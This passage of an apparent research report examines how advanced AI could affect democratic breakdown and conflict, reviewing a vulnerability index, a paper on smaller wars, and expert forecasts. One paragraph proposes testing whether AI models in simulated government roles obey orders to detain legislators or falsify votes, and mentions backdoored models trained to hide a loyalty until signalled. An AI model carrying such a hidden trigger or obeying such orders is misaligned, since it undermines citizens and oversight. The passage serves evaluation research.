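Governments still depend heavily on people for money. In the rich countries of the OECD, taxes on personal income and social security contributions supply about half of all tax revenue, and taxes on company profits supply about an eighth. If AI halved the taxes from work and a government made up the loss by taxing AI profits, profits would supply about 37 per cent of tax revenue (12 + 25), compared with the roughly 60 per cent of revenue that Saudi Arabia's government gets from oil. Even a very large shock to jobs would leave most rich countries much less dependent on profits than an oil state is on oil, though lower wages would also reduce revenue from taxes on spending.

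The table sets out the main premises and how researchers could test them.

| Premise | Evidence so far | What would change the picture |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most human workers | Not yet; American payrolls show fewer young people in exposed jobs but no widespread losses | Falling employment and pay at all ages |
| Governments stop relying on taxes from work | Not yet | A steep rise in the share of revenue from AI profits |
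| Armies need few soldiers | Not yet; Latvia and Denmark have recently expanded conscription | Forces that hold territory or police cities without troops |
| AI obeys orders that people would refuse | Researchers can test this on current models | Systems in government that carry out illegal orders |
| Rulers withdraw rights when they no longer need people | Disputed evidence from oil states | Cuts in rights that follow automation, not a change of leader |

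The fourth premise is the easiest to test directly. Researchers could place AI models in simulated government jobs, order them to detain legislators or falsify a vote count, and record how often they refuse. They could repeat the test whenever a company released a new model or a government adopted one. Finding a hidden loyalty would be much harder, because a developer could train a model to behave normally until it received a particular signal.

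Researchers cannot yet test the last premise on AI, because no government has stopped needing its people. The first useful evidence would probably come from small, rich autocracies that automate their security forces early. Citizens of these states have few political rights to lose, so researchers would have to check whether rulers cut the public jobs and benefits that now keep citizens loyal.

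## Expert scores and forecasts that combine AI with country risk

A few groups have tried to combine AI and country risk in a single estimate, either by scoring countries' exposure or by asking experts for probabilities. Only one of the exercises described here, a 2026 forecast about eight large democracies, gives a numerical estimate of the risk of democratic breakdown if AI advances fast. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for civil war.

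### A pilot index of vulnerability

CORDA, a student group that works on AI and democracy, has built a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to what it calls AI-amplified democratic backsliding. Higher scores mean less vulnerable countries. The index has five parts, which the group calls drivers. The last column of the table gives each driver's nearest equivalent in the research on instability.

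| Driver | What AI might do | Nearest established predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Economic inequality | Replace workers and let governments rely less on income tax | Gini coefficient |
| Information environment | Spread fake content and targeted propaganda | None |
| Elite defection | Concentrate capital and split the elite | Turchin's elite overproduction, loosely |
| State capacity | Develop faster than governments can regulate it | Income or infant mortality, as rough proxies |
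| Polarisation | Amplify outrage through social media feeds | Factionalism |

The group collected 117 indicators, put them on a common scale, averaged them within each driver and took the simple mean of the five drivers. Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies, and the group thinks their strong institutions protect them.

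That ranking follows partly from the design. Only 29 of the 117 indicators concern AI. The other 88 measure the general health of a democracy, and the group included them so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies with the same AI capability. China's low score therefore mostly reflects how authoritarian it already is, and it cannot predict a democratic breakdown there because China is not a democracy. A better test would compare countries that are equally democratic today and check whether those with lower scores lose more of their democracy over the next decade.

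Polarisation affects the ranking less than the other drivers because its scores span only 32.3 points across the 27 countries, against roughly 60 for each of the others. With equal weights, it can separate two countries by at most 6.5 points (32.3 ÷ 5), while each other driver can separate them by about 12. Yet factionalism, its nearest equivalent in the Task Force model, is that model's strongest predictor. The polarisation indicators also agree poorly with one another, so they may not measure the same thing.

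### How the weights change a country's score

New Zealand ranks tenth on the published index. When the group replaced the simple mean with a geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, New Zealand dropped to nineteenth. One weak score lowers a geometric mean more than a simple mean, and New Zealand's weak score is for polarisation.

The table shows the effect with invented scores. Like New Zealand, the uneven country has one weak spot. It scores 80 on four drivers and 40 on polarisation, while the even country scores 71 on all five.

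| Method | Uneven country | Even country |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| Geometric mean | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Simple mean, polarisation counted twice | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Simple mean, polarisation left out | 80.0 | 71.0 |

The uneven country is safer under two methods and more vulnerable under the other two. The Task Force could estimate its weights from 117 past crises, but there are no past cases of AI-driven breakdown to help choose among these methods. The group tested other weights and ways of filling gaps in the data, and the ranking was almost always stable except under the geometric mean.

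Missing data can also distort scores, because the index averages only the indicators available for each country. A government that stopped publishing an embarrassing statistic could improve its score.

The group says its index leaves out surveillance, loyalty screening, and the risk that a leader replaces officials with obedient AI. It says the index also omits benefits, such as better fact-checking, and treats AI as a tool without aims of its own. Surveillance is the most serious omission, because unrest in China is among the best-documented effects of AI on any form of instability.

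According to Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, an older index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy instead rates the AI policies and practices of 80 countries. The Center found broad agreement on principles such as transparency but slow enforcement, so a good policy record may be a poor guide to how a country would cope with a leader determined to abuse AI.

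### Whether smaller wars make AI more dangerous

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study the reverse of this report's question. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war raise the risk of three kinds of global catastrophe as AI improves.

| Outcome | How smaller wars might contribute | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
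| Great-power war | Proxy wars, shifting alliances and disinformation, battlefield testing of AI weapons | Likely to increase, perhaps only slightly |
| Catastrophic terrorism | Skills learned in war zones, AI help with planning, AI help with coordination between groups | Likely or probable to increase |
| Loss of control over AI | Hasty deployment, AI doing the work of missing officials, failures that are harder to notice | Plausible but too speculative to grade |

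For great-power war they use two formulas. One follows a single conflict step by step:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers × share of those that escalate × (1 − share defused)

One formula's result is labeled a probability given that a smaller war has begun, but it is a yearly frequency because the formula includes the rate of such wars. The other formula multiplies the existing risk of great-power war by a factor for the effect of smaller wars, where 1.0 means no effect.

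They grade how likely each term is to rise, but not by how much, using the scale on which British intelligence analysts express probability, where "likely or probable" means 55 to 75 per cent. Suppose great powers back opposing sides in 20 per cent of smaller wars, 10 per cent of those escalate, and diplomats fail to defuse 10 per cent of the dangerous cases. Then 0.2 per cent of smaller wars become great-power wars (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). If AI raised the three figures to 25, 12.5 and 15 per cent, the result would more than double to 0.47 per cent. If AI raised each figure only slightly, the result would barely change, but the grades would be the same.

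Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. But they argue that leaders at the time had hours to decide and reliable ways to talk to each other, and that AI may remove both. All their grades assume that smaller states and armed groups obtain highly capable AI.

The paper is still useful on how wars spread and persist once they have begun. It cites a formal model in which propaganda prolongs war by making the two populations disagree about who is winning, and a survey in which 75 per cent of United Nations peacekeepers said disinformation affected their safety.

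It also suggests that AI could affect war in neighbouring countries, a predictor that seems out of its reach. Fighters carry skills across borders, and researchers have long found that wars spread along borders and alliances. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the rise in attacks came before those reports. So far human skill has spread, but if trained operators and self-guiding drones began to move together, a neighbour's war might become more dangerous than it was between 1955 and 2003, and the Task Force's weight on it would be too low.

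### A forecast for eight large democracies

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to forecasting AI and democratic breakdown together. In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. One question concerned the world's ten largest economies. The EIU's Democracy Index classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

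Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states to stay at about two until 2040. If AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance of four or more, meaning that at least two of the eight democracies would have become authoritarian, and a 5 per cent chance of five or more. Experts who expected the most damage pointed to AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression.

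To compare this with past rates, assume that all eight countries face the same risk and that one country's fate does not affect another's.

| Yearly risk for each democracy | Risk for each by 2040 | Chance that at least two fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (Treisman's estimate for the United States) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.53% (the rough estimate from recent erosion, one in 190) | 7% | 11% |
| 0.9% (the risk that the experts' 25% implies) | 12% | 25% |

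The experts' figure is about 250 times what Treisman's model implies and a little more than twice what the erosion data imply. Assuming that countries' risks are independent exaggerates the gap. If AI harmed several countries at once, or leaders copied one another, joint failures would be more common, and a smaller risk for each country would produce the same 25 per cent.

The institute's threshold is also harder to reach than the loss of democracy in the other two rows, because a country would have to fall through the EIU's "hybrid" category between democracy and authoritarian rule. The United States scored 7.65 in 2025 and would count as authoritarian at 4 or below. It lost 0.40 points in the previous ten years, and at that pace it would need about 90 more years to reach 4. Democracy Without Borders reports that only one country, Angola, became authoritarian on the index in 2025, and that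 full democracies remained highly stable.

V-Dem's data look worse for the same countries. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* (2026) lists Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries where democracy is declining, and V-Dem already classes India as an autocracy. A forecast based on V-Dem's categories would have started from a different count and might have produced a much higher probability.

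Forecasters who give 25 per cent must believe that AI will break the historical pattern. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, reports that the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that rich economies would be growing by at least 10 per cent a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. On Treisman's estimates, eight extra points of growth would roughly halve the yearly risk of breakdown (0.92⁸ = 0.51), though few democracies have grown that fast for long. The experts therefore expect AI's political dangers to outweigh the protection that growth has historically given. The 25 per cent forecast puts a probability on the theorists' argument about rulers who need fewer people, but it is not independent evidence for that argument.

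The design of the question is another reason for caution. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that even the slowest of the institute's scenarios described something close to human-level AI. Progress since then has weakened that objection. A remaining problem is that AI experts know more about AI than about how democracies fail.

### Surveys that count opinions

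Other surveys ask what people expect, without asking for a probability. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey of 362 people that they conducted for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, between April and June 2026. Respondents' top concerns about AI included democratic backsliding, job losses and the capture of regulators by AI firms. Only 5 per cent thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Their companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, adds that 68 per cent expected the productivity gains to go mainly to rich countries or a few private actors.

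The respondents were mostly CFR members, and of those who gave details, 84 per cent lived in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older. Their worry shows that the idea is now mainstream among foreign policy specialists, but it can't be converted into a risk estimate. Neither can the results of an older survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), in which 53 per cent of officials expected AI to threaten American democracy and 59 per cent expected more polarisation.

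In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists for the Atlantic Council, another think tank. Of these, 36 per cent expected Russia to break up within ten years through revolution, civil war or political disintegration. Separately, 56 per cent thought AI's effect on world affairs would be positive, but the survey did not connect this question to the one about Russia. The 36 per cent is the share of respondents who expected a breakup, not an estimate of its probability. At the average rate of about 2 per cent a year, a country has about an 18 per cent chance of an onset of instability within ten years, and most onsets do not break up the country.

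### How often experts have been right

The best record of expert forecasts about democratic erosion comes from Bright Line Watch, a project that regularly surveys political scientists about American democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared their forecasts with what happened for 69 harmful events, such as deadly violence over an election result. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45 per cent, but 22 per cent of them happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44 per cent and 11 per cent of the events happened. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate, but they still overestimated the probability by almost 20 percentage points.

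In Little's test, accuracy is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, and perfect foresight would score zero. Individual experts scored 0.20, the median of all the experts scored 0.17, and the median corrected for past pessimism scored 0.10. The correction has since had one success. It cut from 50 to 14 per cent the forecast chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, by June 2025, and she kept her job.

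Only one of the 40 events that the median expert gave less than a 50 per cent chance happened. If AI experts were equally pessimistic about the eight democracies, the true probability could be a few per cent rather than their 25 per cent. But Little's events all come from one country and cluster around a few elections, and nearly all were due before the sharp American decline of 2025. He also has a stake in the finding, because he and Meng had argued that pessimism distorts democracy ratings. Experts sometimes raise their ratings. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 568 political scientists surveyed in July saw a partial recovery from the low points of Trump's second term.

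Forecasts of conflict have a mixed record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked more than 1,500 forecasts by government intelligence analysts and found that their probabilities matched events well. Long-range forecasts are harder. Tetlock and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to state borders, a topic closer to civil war. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

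Experts have come to expect faster AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median researcher's date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Experts also disagree widely. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. If experts are still underestimating AI, the rapid progress that the institute's question assumes may be more likely than they think, while the political damage they attach to it may be less likely. The first error would make the overall risk higher than they estimate and the second would make it lower, and nobody has measured which is larger.

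Forecasters could start to measure it with questions that resolve soon. The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, averages the probabilities of 39 observable events and has base rates for 2021 to 2024. Its organisers compare the forecasts with Bright Line Watch's surveys, and its first period closes at the end of 2026. The index does not directly concern AI, but the organisers could add events such as an agency using AI to choose which officials to dismiss. They could also ask the same questions about several countries that are adopting AI at different speeds.
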